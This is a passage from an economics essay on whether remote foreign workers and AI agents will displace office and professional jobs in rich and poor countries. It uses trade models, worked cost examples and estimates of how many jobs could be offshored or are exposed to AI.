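Trade can also grow for reasons unrelated to distance, such as more people abroad learning the relevant skills. Between 2005 and 2019, exports of other business services from China and from India grew by 12% a year, or nearly fivefold overall. At that pace, trade triples in about ten years. Baldwin and Dingel thought even a tripling would do little for a country's development, but it would take less to harm a particular occupation in a rich country.

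### Language, persuasion and social context

Files reach Bangalore as quickly as Boston, so much of the distance that matters for office work isn't physical. Baldwin and Dingel borrow a broader measure that adds cultural, administrative and economic differences to geographic ones. By this measure, a French speaker in Quebec can be further from a New York employer than an English speaker in Calgary, even though Calgary is physically much further away.

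They found evidence for this in O*NET, a US database that rates how important various skills are to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. Jobs that people can do from home typically depend more on English, speaking and writing well, persuasion and social perceptiveness than other jobs do. The highest score for English, 4.96, belongs to public relations specialists, who can easily work from home. A specialist in Hanoi is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for one in Seattle.

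This finding weakens the simplest version of Baldwin's argument, that anyone who can work from home can lose the job to someone abroad, because the jobs that are easiest to do remotely are often hard for someone from a different culture.

The trade estimates support this. Pairs of G20 countries that share a language trade about 49% more in other business services than otherwise similar pairs, and pairs whose legal systems have a common origin trade about 19% more.

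But an average doesn't show how widely the ratings vary across occupations. Sales engineers and mathematical technicians can both work from home, yet persuasion scores 4.25 for the engineers and 1.66 for the technicians. The ratings also measure how much a skill matters to the job, not how much worse a foreign worker would be at it. A Filipino bookkeeper who has served American clients for ten years may know their habits very well.

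Software has lowered the language barrier more than any other. If machine translation gave every pair of countries the full benefit of a shared language, trade between pairs that lack one might rise by about half. That would be a large gain for Brazil, but not for India, which already shares English with the US. Workers would still have to learn what American clients find persuasive, so the benefit would probably be smaller than the estimate suggests.

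### How small cuts could have large effects

Baldwin and Dingel also considered whether their reassuring result was only a product of their model's assumptions. The standard equation assumes that a given percentage fall in costs always has the same percentage effect on trade, which implies that rich and poor countries' exports rise in the same proportion. Baldwin and Dingel had little evidence for either claim, so they built a second model that didn't rely on them.

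In this model, a rich North and a poorer South trade both goods and services. The North produces more per hour at everything, but its lead is larger in some tasks than in others. Innovation in services is usually slow, so know-how has time to spread and the North's lead is about the same in most tasks. In a few sophisticated services, such as finance and engineering, constant innovation keeps its lead large. A graph of the lead across all service tasks is shaped like a hockey stick, flat for most tasks and turning up at the end.

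A made-up example shows why the flat part matters. Suppose Northern wages are four times Southern ones, and Northerners produce twice as much per hour in every ordinary task. Without any cost of distance, the South would do this work for half the Northern price. If distance multiplies the Southern price by 2.1, Southern work costs 105% of the Northern price, so the South exports none of it. If the multiplier falls by 10%, to 1.89, Southern work costs 94.5% of the Northern price, and every ordinary task becomes cheaper in the South at once. The same fall lets the North export only a few more of its sophisticated services.

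In the full model, Southern wages then rise relative to Northern ones, which keeps some of the tasks in the North. The model also depends on a large goods sector with fairly free trade, because goods trade largely determines the wage gap. Without such a sector, wages would already have adjusted until each region could export some services.

Baldwin and Dingel had some reason to think services might work this way. Rich countries sell about 75% of the world's service exports, mostly in traditional fields such as finance, transport and tourism, but developing countries already have the advantage in office and professional work sold through digital platforms. These facts are consistent with a hockey stick but don't establish one, and Baldwin and Dingel wrote that checking would take substantial research. If Baldwin's later claim that language models spread know-how is right, the models would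 flatten the curve further and make this version more realistic.

In the gravity model, a small trade flow today is a good reason to expect a small one in a few years. In the second model, the South exports no services until costs reach the threshold, so a small flow today is little help in predicting later ones. The second model is still only a possibility, but it makes today's low trade a weak reason to dismiss Baldwin's 2019 worry.

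### Cheaper tasks and whole jobs

The sceptical case about AI rests on the fact that most professional jobs include some tasks that AI does well and others that it doesn't. Suppose a lawyer spends 40% of her time drafting and the rest advising clients and negotiating. If AI did all the drafting, she could handle about 67% more cases. Further improvements in drafting couldn't raise that figure, because the rest of the work on each case would still take her as long as before. The firm might then need fewer lawyers, but only if it couldn't find more cases.

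The savings from cheaper offshoring can also benefit the workers whose tasks move abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect and weigh it against the labour-supply effect, the downward pressure on wages from workers who need new tasks. A large country also faces a relative-price effect, because its extra output lowers the price of what it sells, which can reduce the wages of the workers who make it.

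When the cost of offshoring falls by 10%, a firm that already spends $1 million a year abroad saves $100,000, while a firm with nobody abroad saves almost nothing. In the simplest version of the model, where only the productivity effect operates, the wage gain is at most I/(1−I) times a small fall in offshoring costs, where I is the share of tasks already abroad. A 10% fall therefore raises wages by at most about 0.5% if that share is 5%, and by at most about 6.7% if it is 40%.

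Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg applied the same reasoning to skilled work, such as reading X-rays and writing software. In a small country that takes world prices as given, professionals gain when their own tasks become easier to offshore. In a large country such as the US, the relative-price effect works against them and may leave them worse off.

The gain also depends on who keeps the wage saving. A London firm that hires someone in Manila at Manila wages keeps the difference between the two cities' wages, and competition eventually passes it on to workers in the firm's home country. If the same person moved to London and earned a London wage, the migrant would keep the difference instead. If firms competed for telemigrants until telemigrants' pay approached rich-country levels, the productivity effect would shrink.

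Kohler and Wrona (2010), in *Offshoring Tasks, yet Creating Jobs?*, studied the productivity effect in a model with unemployment, where workers and firms take time to find each other. In this model, offshoring destroys jobs as more tasks move abroad and creates jobs through cost savings. They identified conditions under which it creates more jobs than it destroys, but employment doesn't always move steadily in one direction as offshoring gets cheaper. Wright (2013), in *Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring*, used the same framework to compare the jobs that offshoring directly displaces with those that come from higher output.

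This argument is in some tension with the one from telemigration's small base. If telemigration stays small, few professionals lose tasks to it, but the savings that would compensate them also stay small.

### Displacement and reinstatement

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a displacement effect, in which automation takes tasks away from workers, and an opposing reinstatement effect, in which new tasks where people have the advantage bring work back. Higher productivity also raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do.

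Suppose an accounting firm employs 100 people and AI takes over a fifth of their work, which leaves enough for 80. Lower fees attract 10% more business, which raises the number to 88. If clients also want a new service, such as regular advice that used to be too expensive, and it takes 12 people, the firm employs 100 again. Some of the new work may be checking AI's output, which adds to the cost of using AI but also gives people paid work.

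The mechanism is sound, but it has worked less well in recent decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded from industry data that US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened. New tasks may appear too slowly to replace the old ones. They also may not go to the same people or stay in the same country, since a firm can send a new task to Manila, or give it to AI, as easily as an old one.

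### How much more people buy

Whether a profession shrinks when each unit of its work takes less labour depends largely on how much more people buy at the lower price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, expresses this as:

L = D(p) / A

If output per worker rises and nothing else changes, employment falls. But in a competitive market, higher output per worker also lowers the price, so people buy more. The net effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. Employment rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

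Suppose that AI reduces both the labour needed for each unit of work and its price by 30%:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in amount bought | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

The technology is the same in all three rows, so an exposure score can't tell them apart.

Bessen used this to explain a puzzle in manufacturing. Over the 19th century, output per hour in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry employed more workers. The industry later shrank from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Steel and cars also gained jobs for decades before they lost them.

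His explanation is that demand gets less elastic as people's needs are met. When cloth was expensive, many people had only one set of clothes, and a lower price let them buy a second. Once cloth was cheap enough to use for curtains, further price cuts increased sales only a little. If this is also true of professional work, the safest professions are those whose services many people currently go without. For example, many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one, but few companies need more payroll work than they already get.

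Professional work differs from cotton in some ways that make the 20% gain less likely. That gain depends on the price falling by as much as the labour per unit. If labour per unit falls by 30% but firms lower the price by only 15%, employment falls by about 11% even at an elasticity of 1.5. Much office work is also an input to something else. Bookkeeping is a small part of the cost of running a restaurant, so cheaper bookkeeping does little to bring in diners or increase demand for bookkeeping. L also includes everyone who does the work, wherever they live, so a profession could grow worldwide while it shrinks in rich countries.

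### The pace of organisations

Even if AI could replace much of a profession, employers would still have to reorganise around it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

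Offices have similar bottlenecks. A bank could ask AI to assess a loan application today, but before it relies on the answer it has to connect its records to the system, satisfy its regulator, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. None of these steps gets much faster when the model improves.

The argument goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who came to agree with them out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood their view. AI's progress since then doesn't refute their forecast, because they didn't base it on weak models.

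If they are right, Baldwin's mismatch of speeds looks much less dangerous. Slow organisations could spread the job losses over 15 years instead of five, a pace that left nobody out of work in the made-up example of 100 office workers.

But a delay doesn't protect a profession permanently, and Kapoor and colleagues don't want it to. They criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. They think bottlenecks should be studied and often removed. They count bans on legal advice from AI among the obstacles to progress, so their argument gives little support to anyone hoping that regulation will save lawyers' jobs.

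Some employers can also avoid the delay. A new firm that builds its work around AI has no old routines to change, and it can take clients from established firms. An established firm can stop replacing people who leave, which takes much less reorganisation than dismissing staff. The argument that change will be slow therefore applies better to people who already have permanent jobs than to those looking for one.

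### Agents that finish whole assignments

The best reply to the sceptics is that AI agents can now do more than isolated tasks. If an agent can carry an assignment from the first instruction to the finished report, it matters less that some steps used to need a person.

The model by Demirer and colleagues, in which a person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps, explains how this could change jobs suddenly. Suppose an assignment has five steps, each of which takes a person an hour at $50. Checking takes half an hour, whether the person checks one step or only the final output. If a check finds a mistake, the person redoes whatever it covered by hand. Ignoring the price of the AI, the costs are:

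| Reliability of AI at each step (hypothetical) | Person checks every step | Person checks only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $175 | $193 |
| 90% | $150 | $127 |
| 95% | $137.50 | $82 |
| 99% | $127.50 | $37 |

At 80% reliability per step, checking every step is cheaper, because a chain of five steps is entirely right only a third of the time. At about 85%, checking only the end becomes cheaper. Raising reliability by one percentage point saves $2.50 when a person checks every step, but about $8 when a chain checked only at the end improves from 90% to 91%. A firm that saw little benefit from several better models might therefore reorganise its work after the next one. By this logic, a period of little change is weak evidence of how much AI will eventually change a job.

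Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in how people currently use AI. They combined ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use it for, and looked at where each step falls in a workflow. The steps AI carried out were next to each other much more often than expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do the same kind of step in workflows where it did the neighbouring steps. For most occupations, the researchers had to use a language model to order the steps, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had ordered. These findings are evidence that chaining affects which steps AI does, but not yet that it reduces employment.

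In the model, AI can make jobs either broader or narrower. It reduces the skill needed for the tasks a worker keeps, which makes it cheaper to give one person a broad job, but it can also make it cheaper to divide the work among several people. In some cases, the firm may employ a single, less-skilled worker to check what the AI produces. The job would then still exist, but it might no longer pay a professional's salary. Direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks within real projects is still limited, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*.

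The sceptics can answer that completing assignments is only part of a professional's job. Someone still has to decide which report is worth writing, notice that the client asked the wrong question, and take the blame if the work goes badly. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that agents produced. Professionals valued for their open-ended work are still hard to replace.

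But a firm may need far fewer of those professionals. In the example, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step reduces the human labour in an assignment by about 85%. Clients would have to commission almost seven times as many assignments to keep the same number of people employed. If the agent reduced labour by only 30%, they would need to commission 43% more. Bessen argues that demand becomes less elastic as prices fall, so a sevenfold increase is much less likely than a 43% one. His formula also assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them completely, and he thought complete replacement was rare. If agents come to do both the assignment and the checking, selling more assignments creates no extra work for people.

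## The case that AI replaces offshore workers first

AI agents could take work from offshore workers in countries like the Philippines before they take it from professionals in London. Baldwin treats remote workers and software as both displacing white-collar workers in rich countries, but they also compete with each other. A firm sends its invoices to Manila because wages there are low. If software can process them for less, low wages are no longer a reason to send them there.

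Investors have already acted on this fear. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. The world's largest call-centre company then lost over a quarter of its market value in a single morning, according to Under Development's *AI could keep poor countries poor*.

### The end of wage arbitrage

A job is easy to send abroad if it is entirely digital, has a clear output and is easy to check. As Under Development points out, those traits also make a job easy to automate.

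Low wages are unlikely to protect the jobs of workers in poor countries, because those wages hold steady or rise while AI gets cheaper. Under Development estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 50 each year. Even workers who keep their jobs can't charge more than the AI alternative costs.

In the earlier cost example, AI with 20 minutes of local checking cost about $18.70 a task, so the remote worker would have to accept less than $8.90 an hour to compete. That limit would fall only to about $7.90 if the AI were free, but to about $2.10 if checking took three minutes instead. A freelancer on $4.90 an hour, the average Baldwin cited, would keep the task until checking took less than about ten minutes. Low wages therefore protect offshore workers only while the AI's output takes substantial time to check.

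Exporting countries could lose a way to develop their economies as well as the jobs. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) describes wage arbitrage as the main way poor countries have entered world markets and learned to make more valuable things. Kenya, for example, hopes to gain a million outsourcing jobs in five years. If AI takes that work, the money goes to AI companies in rich countries, and Kenyan workers don't get the training those jobs would have provided.

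Some experimental evidence suggests that exporting teaches people to do better work. Under Development describes a study in which researchers randomly allocated foreign orders to small Egyptian rug workshops. The workshops that exported reported profits 16% to 26% higher and eventually made better rugs with the same looms and materials. An office that serves demanding foreign clients could plausibly learn the same way.

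Both essays expect more capable AI to be worse for exporting countries. The most detailed model of the question has a more surprising result.

### A world of routine workers and problem-solvers

Ide and Talamas (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, divide the world into an Advanced Economy and an Emerging Economy. They build on their one-economy model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, where each job brings a problem of unknown difficulty. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems she can solve alone. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", and each question takes up a fraction h of the time a job takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support this many workers:

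n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Suppose answering a question takes half as long as doing a job, and workers can solve half their problems themselves. One solver can then support four workers. If she can solve 90% of problems, the team completes 3.6 jobs on average (4 × 0.9). Working separately, the same five people would complete 2.9 (4 × 0.5 + 0.9).

Firms therefore keep their most knowledgeable people away from routine work. Before AI, the Advanced Economy specialises in problem-solving and the Emerging Economy in routine work. When a claims processor in Manila passes unusual cases to a specialist in Chicago, the US is exporting problem-solving.

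In the model, firms turn computing power ("compute") into AI agents. Every agent has the same level of knowledge and is a perfect substitute for a person who knows as much. Compute is so plentiful that some agents have to work alone, which makes the rent for any agent equal to what it can produce alone. All the compute is in the Advanced Economy.

AI adds a huge workforce whose members all have the same level of knowledge, whereas opening another country to offshoring adds people whose knowledge varies.

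### Why better AI could bring offshoring back

In this model, AI is "basic" if its knowledge matches a routine worker's and "sophisticated" if it matches a solver's. The difference matters for trade. Suppose the Advanced Economy has ten solvers who each support four workers, and that ten of these 40 workers are at home and 30 are abroad.

Basic AI adds routine workers in the form of AI agents running in the Advanced Economy's data centres. The best solvers switch to supervising these agents, because the agents are cheap and know more than most of the human workers. If five of the ten solvers switch, the other five can support only 20 people, ten at home and ten abroad. Of the 20 foreign workers who lose their support, the four most knowledgeable become solvers for the other 16. The Advanced Economy's exports of problem-solving fall by two thirds. If eight solvers switched, the remaining two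 could not support even the ten workers at home, and the Advanced Economy would have to import help.

Sophisticated AI has the opposite effect, because the data centres now supply solvers. If they provide as much help as five more human solvers, they can support another 20 workers. That help goes to the Emerging Economy, where some human solvers can't match its price and return to routine work. The Advanced Economy exports more problem-solving than before.

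IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) explains the second result through labor demand. When there are more human and artificial problem-solvers, it is profitable to employ more routine workers for them to support.

The model therefore supports the claim that AI replaces offshore workers first, but only when AI is basic. The result is purely theoretical, and the paper's replication code (2025) runs simulations using no outside data.

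### Who gains and who loses

The table shows wages calculated from the one-economy version of the model. It uses a case that Ide and Talamas plot, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and answering a question takes half as long as doing a job. A wage of 1 equals the value of one completed job.

| Problems a person can solve alone | Wage before AI | With basic AI (solves 42.5%) | With sophisticated AI (solves 85%) |
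|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, because their wage falls to the rent of an AI agent. The most knowledgeable gain from both basic and sophisticated AI, since they can supervise cheap agents. The least knowledgeable lose from basic AI, which competes with them and takes away their best solvers, but gain from sophisticated AI, which gives them cheap help. Basic AI also promotes the person who can solve 60% of problems from routine worker to solver, but she earns slightly less than before.

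If teams form freely across borders, pay depends on what people know rather than where they live, so roughly the same pattern of gains and losses should hold in both regions. With basic AI, most of the losers would be in the Emerging Economy, because more of its people do routine work. But routine office workers in rich countries would lose too, and a top engineer in Bangalore would gain. With sophisticated AI, call-centre staff in Manila would gain and mid-level specialists everywhere would lose. The rent on compute goes to its owners, who are mostly in the Advanced Economy.

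### Restricting what AI may do alone

These wages assume autonomous AI, which can carry out jobs as well as give advice. Ide and Talamas also consider a rule that limits AI to advising people. If the rule applies worldwide, it shifts the gains towards less skilled workers, because AI still helps them but no longer competes with them. In the case above, the wage of the least knowledgeable person rises from 0.27 to 0.43 with basic AI, and from 0.43 to 0.85 with sophisticated AI. However, total output falls because some compute sits idle.

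Ide and Talamas find that a ban in the Emerging Economy alone does little for less skilled workers and harms the region's most knowledgeable people. This is probably because agents in the Advanced Economy still compete for the same routine work, while experts in the Emerging Economy can no longer supervise them. Slides for a 2025 talk, also titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, conclude that only countries that host compute can meaningfully regulate autonomy. If so, the Philippines could not protect its call centres by restricting AI at home.

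### How much depends on the assumptions

The location of compute affects the trade results more than the wage results, at least if firms can easily rent compute across borders. When a worker in Nairobi asks a model on a server in Oregon for help, Kenya imports problem-solving. If the server is in Nairobi, the worker gets the same help without any import. Moving data centres to poorer countries could therefore weaken or reverse the predicted change in trade without changing anyone's work, though it would change which country receives the rent on the compute.

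Compute seems unlikely to move out of rich countries on a large scale. Lokshin's *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* models trade in compute among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust can cancel out the advantage of cheap electricity. The assumption that all compute is in rich countries is therefore an exaggeration, but a reasonable one.

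Perfect substitution is harder to defend because real AI systems don't match any one person's knowledge. They may draft a contract better than a junior lawyer and still be unable to deal with the client. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* treats full autonomy and advice alone as two extremes, with most real uses in between. That leaves a wide range of outcomes for offshore workers. In the basic case, the least knowledgeable person's wage falls by a quarter if AI is fully autonomous and rises by about a fifth if it only gives advice.

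Whether AI counts as basic also depends on how easily people can work together. In the case above, a solver before AI must be able to solve at least 76% of problems. Halving the time a question takes raises that threshold to 88%, because each solver can support more people, so firms need fewer solvers. An AI that solves 85% of problems would then be basic instead of sophisticated. Baldwin's two forces can therefore work against each other, because better communication makes offshoring easier but can also turn an AI that would have increased offshoring into one that reduces it.

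For exporting countries, the model's most important assumption is that there is always more work than people and AI agents can do, so nobody is unemployed. In an extension where compute outstrips the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The optimistic result for sophisticated AI would then disappear, and the claim in the two essays on wage arbitrage that better AI is worse for these countries would be correct. A payroll office has a fixed number of payslips to produce, so it may be closer to the extension than to the main model.

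*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) studies a country that buys AI agents from abroad and whose wages can fall only so far before people stop working. Suppose a local accountant does a task for $10, an agent costs its foreign supplier $1 to run, and the supplier keeps half of the $9 saving. The accountant's employer then pays the supplier $5.50, which leaves the country, and the accountant may not find other work. If the employer is an exporter, its lower costs can help it sell more abroad, and those sales help pay for the agents.

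Using Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati calculates that when suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving, further use of agents in local services reduces the country's value added (measured at constant prices), however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66%. No one yet knows what share suppliers keep, so these thresholds are not forecasts. They suggest that a Philippine outsourcing firm that adopts agents itself could still benefit its country. But cheaper AI may lower the price foreign clients will pay for the firm's services, and Levy Yeyati finds that a lower export price makes it harder to keep incomes up.

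### Baldwin and Forslid's opposite assumption

In *Globotics and Development*, Baldwin and Forslid (2023) expect digital technology to open a new route out of poverty, whereas the wage-arbitrage essays expect it to close one. They call their paper a thought-piece built on an extreme thought experiment, in which technology makes manufacturing almost jobless but leaves the cost of shipping goods unchanged. In services, technology makes trade much cheaper, but the work still needs nearly as many people.

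They start from the gap in production costs between a rich North and a poorer South:

cost gap = θ × (1 − Southern labour cost / Northern labour cost)

Here θ (theta) is labour's share of the total cost in the North. Both labour costs are per unit of output, so they allow for differences in productivity. All other inputs cost the same everywhere. The South exports a service if the gap is larger than the cost of supplying it from a distance.

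Suppose Southern labour costs 40% as much as Northern labour for the same output:

| Labour's share of cost (hypothetical) | Cost gap | Traded if distance adds 60%? | If it adds 30%? | If it adds 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 24% | No | No | Yes |
| 10% | 6% | No | No | No |

Baldwin and Forslid expect trade in services to grow from none to a lot. They expect manufacturing to become more local, because once robots do nearly all the work, it makes sense to produce goods close to the customer. Factories would then be more like oil wells, which bring in money but employ few people. Baldwin and Forslid advise poor countries to "think India, not China", by which they mean training people and building lively cities before buying machines.

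Pessimists now make the second half of this argument about offices. If AI does most of the labour in bookkeeping, bookkeeping also moves down the table, and cheap Southern labour stops being an advantage. Baldwin and Forslid justified keeping services in the top row by noting that robotic automation was still mostly in manufacturing. That claim already fit poorly with their own paper's account of how machine learning had made many office tasks automatable, and it is much harder to accept now.

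Baldwin and Forslid disagree with Ide and Talamas because they make different assumptions about whether technology mainly makes office workers easier to reach or can also do their work. In Baldwin and Forslid's model, a firm that wants more office work done still has to hire more people, and the cheapest are in the South, whereas in Ide and Talamas's model it can rent AI agents instead. The table leaves out the possibility that AI narrows the skill gap between Southern and Northern workers, as Baldwin later argued in *Gen AI Changes the Value Proposition of Foreign Remote Workers* (Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade, 2025). A narrower skill gap would widen the cost gap and keep more work in the South.

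### What each side should expect to see

| | Baldwin and Forslid | Ide and Talamas, basic AI | Ide and Talamas, sophisticated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer countries' exports of routine office work | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| People employed in that work | Rise roughly in line with exports | Fall | Rise |
| Mix of tasks exported | More kinds of service | More problem-solving | More routine work |

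Rising exports alone can't settle the argument, because exports rise in two of the three columns. The number of workers per dollar of exports is more useful. If revenue grows much faster than headcount, labour's share of the cost is probably falling, contrary to Baldwin and Forslid's assumption. But revenue per worker also rises when firms raise prices or move into better-paid work, so researchers also need to check prices and tasks.

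Total headcount may also react slowly. Both the Indian and Philippine industries were still growing when Under Development covered them, and fewer new jobs would be an earlier sign of trouble than layoffs. If the wage-arbitrage argument is right, simple tasks such as routine support tickets will go first, leaving exporters with a higher proportion of complex work. Basic AI in Ide and Talamas's model produces a similar shift, but partly because people move up into problem-solving. Tracking individual workers would show whether routine staff were promoted or firms stopped hiring them.

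Data on what poorer countries pay for foreign AI would help distinguish the two cases in which their exports rise. If AI is sophisticated, these countries should buy much more problem-solving from foreign AI suppliers while selling more routine work. In Baldwin and Forslid's case, exports can grow without that rise in imports.

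## Which professional tasks can be sent abroad or done by AI

All of these predictions depend on an estimate of which office work people abroad or software could do. Economists have made such estimates since the 2000s, mostly from job descriptions, and AI researchers now also test models on whole assignments. The two approaches give very different results. By one well-known estimate, language models could speed up at least half the tasks of about a fifth of US workers. But in late 2025, the best AI agent completed only one in 40 freelance projects to a client's standard.

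### Blinder's three questions

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, sorted more than 800 US occupations into four categories. His decision tree has three questions:

1. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the US? A farm worker does, so the job goes into Category IV and stays.
2. If not, does the worker have to be near a particular team or workplace? A programmer doesn't, so the job goes into Category I, the easiest to move.
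3. If so, does that whole workplace have to be in the US? An assembly line doesn't, which puts assemblers in Category II. A stockroom usually does, which puts stock clerks in Category III.

Categories I and II had about 29 million workers, or 22% of US jobs. Adding Category III raises the total to about 38 million, or 29%, so the choice between Blinder's two figures depends on a judgement about jobs like sales manager and shipping clerk. Both figures count jobs that he thought could already be offshored or could be within a decade or two. He did not estimate how many would be.

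Many of the jobs in Blinder's top two categories, which cover jobs that could move abroad, aren't office jobs. Baldwin and Dingel list some of the largest occupations in these categories. Of the roughly ten million workers in the listed occupations, about four million were assemblers, machinists, welders and other factory workers, whose jobs could move because their factories could. If the other occupations in these categories had the same mix, only about 13% of US jobs were office jobs that could move abroad.

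Blinder ranked the occupations by his own judgement. Smith, in *A replication study of Alan Blinder's "How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?"*, reports that when Harvard MBA students repeated the exercise, their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's, but they put the offshorable share anywhere from 21% to 42%. People seem to agree fairly well on which jobs are easier to move than others, but much less on how easy a job must be to move to count as offshorable. Baldwin and Dingel cite two estimates of about 11%, one of which counted only occupations where some offshoring had already begun.

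### Surveys, maps and working from home

Blinder's method does not account for differences in the work done by people with the same job title. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, therefore surveyed households about individual jobs. They defined a job as offshorable if someone could do it from abroad, and measured this from workers' own reports and from professional coders' ratings. They considered the coders' ratings the most accurate, but by every measure roughly 25% of jobs were offshorable.

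Two measures can class the same number of jobs as offshorable but disagree about which ones. Blinder and Krueger's three preferred measures agreed 70% to 80% of the time. Suppose two measures each class 25 out of 100 jobs as offshorable, and agree on 75 of the 100. They disagree on the other 25, so only 12 or 13 jobs, about half of each list, appear on both. An individual worker could therefore learn very little from the national figure, even if it is about right.

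Jensen and Kletzer (2010) used where people work, rather than what their jobs involve, to identify tradable occupations. Customers for most services live all over the country, so if the people who provide a service cluster in a few places, they must be selling it at a distance. Hairdressers work in every town, for example, while software developers concentrate in a few cities. Baldwin and Dingel report that, by this measure, 38% of US workers were in tradable occupations.

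This method is more objective than Blinder's, but it is based on trade within one country, where buyer and seller usually share a language, a currency and most of their laws. A firm in Seattle can therefore sell to customers in Ohio far more easily than a firm in Hanoi can. Some services also cluster because customers travel to them, as they do to casinos in Las Vegas.

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, written during the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET's surveys of working conditions to rule out occupations where, for example, most people work outdoors every day or hardly ever use email. That left 37% of US jobs, which paid 46% of all wages.

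The 37% is better read as an upper limit on the jobs that telemigrants could take over completely. It isn't a count of jobs that could go abroad because, as in the earlier example of the political analyst, it is based on the assumption that the same worker keeps the job. Many American teachers taught from home in 2020, but few schools would have replaced them with teachers in Manila. Conversely, factory assemblers can't work from home, but Blinder classed their jobs as offshorable.

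None of these four measures uses data on the contracts that firms have actually placed abroad.

### From automation risk to AI exposure

Estimates of what machines can do have varied even more. For *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) had machine-learning researchers help judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained an algorithm to predict those judgements from traits such as how much a job depends on dexterity, originality or persuasion, and used it to score 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

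The well-known 47% estimate is based on the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used data on what individual workers did and found that only 9% of jobs across 21 OECD countries were highly automatable. Most jobs that looked automatable from their titles included some task that wasn't.

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, assessed exposure to language models task by task instead of for whole jobs. It counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this rule to the tasks in O*NET. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

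Most of that exposure depended on software that hardly existed yet. By this rule, a chatbot alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, but the figure rose to roughly half when raters assumed developers would build tools around the model, such as one to search a firm's records. Many such tools exist by late 2026, so the larger figure is now more relevant.

Halving the time for a task is also a demanding standard, because it means doubling productivity. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of 20% to 60% in controlled experiments with generative AI, and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Even a 60% gain cuts the time by only 38%, and a 30% gain cuts it by 23%. More than 70% of the experiments also used simple, well-defined tasks, where AI should do best. Many of the tasks that researchers called exposed probably didn't meet their own definition at the time, though they may with newer models,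 since the experiments mostly used older ones.

Predictions about which workers are most exposed have changed too. Frey and Osborne expected machines to threaten low-paid work most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared exposure measures from several newer studies and found that they agreed in ranking well-paid jobs as more exposed. Any such ranking depends on assumptions about what machines are good at, and Frey and Osborne's assumptions held for about ten years.

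### Current measures

In 2025, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues published a refined index for the International Labour Organization (ILO). They scored a detailed list of tasks using a survey of workers, expert judgement and ratings from AI models, then grouped occupations by their average score and how much the scores varied. The variation matters because two jobs with the same average can have very different prospects. If AI can do half of every task in one job and all of half the tasks in another, both average 0.5, but only the second job has tasks that a firm could hand over to AI now.

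In the ILO's index, one in four workers worldwide has a job with some exposure to AI, but only 3.3% are in the highest exposure group, which consists mostly of clerical jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. Within high-income countries, 8.5% of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9% of men's, largely because more women do clerical work. The low figure for low-income countries could understate the risk to their economies, because the exposed jobs there may be the ones that earn export income.

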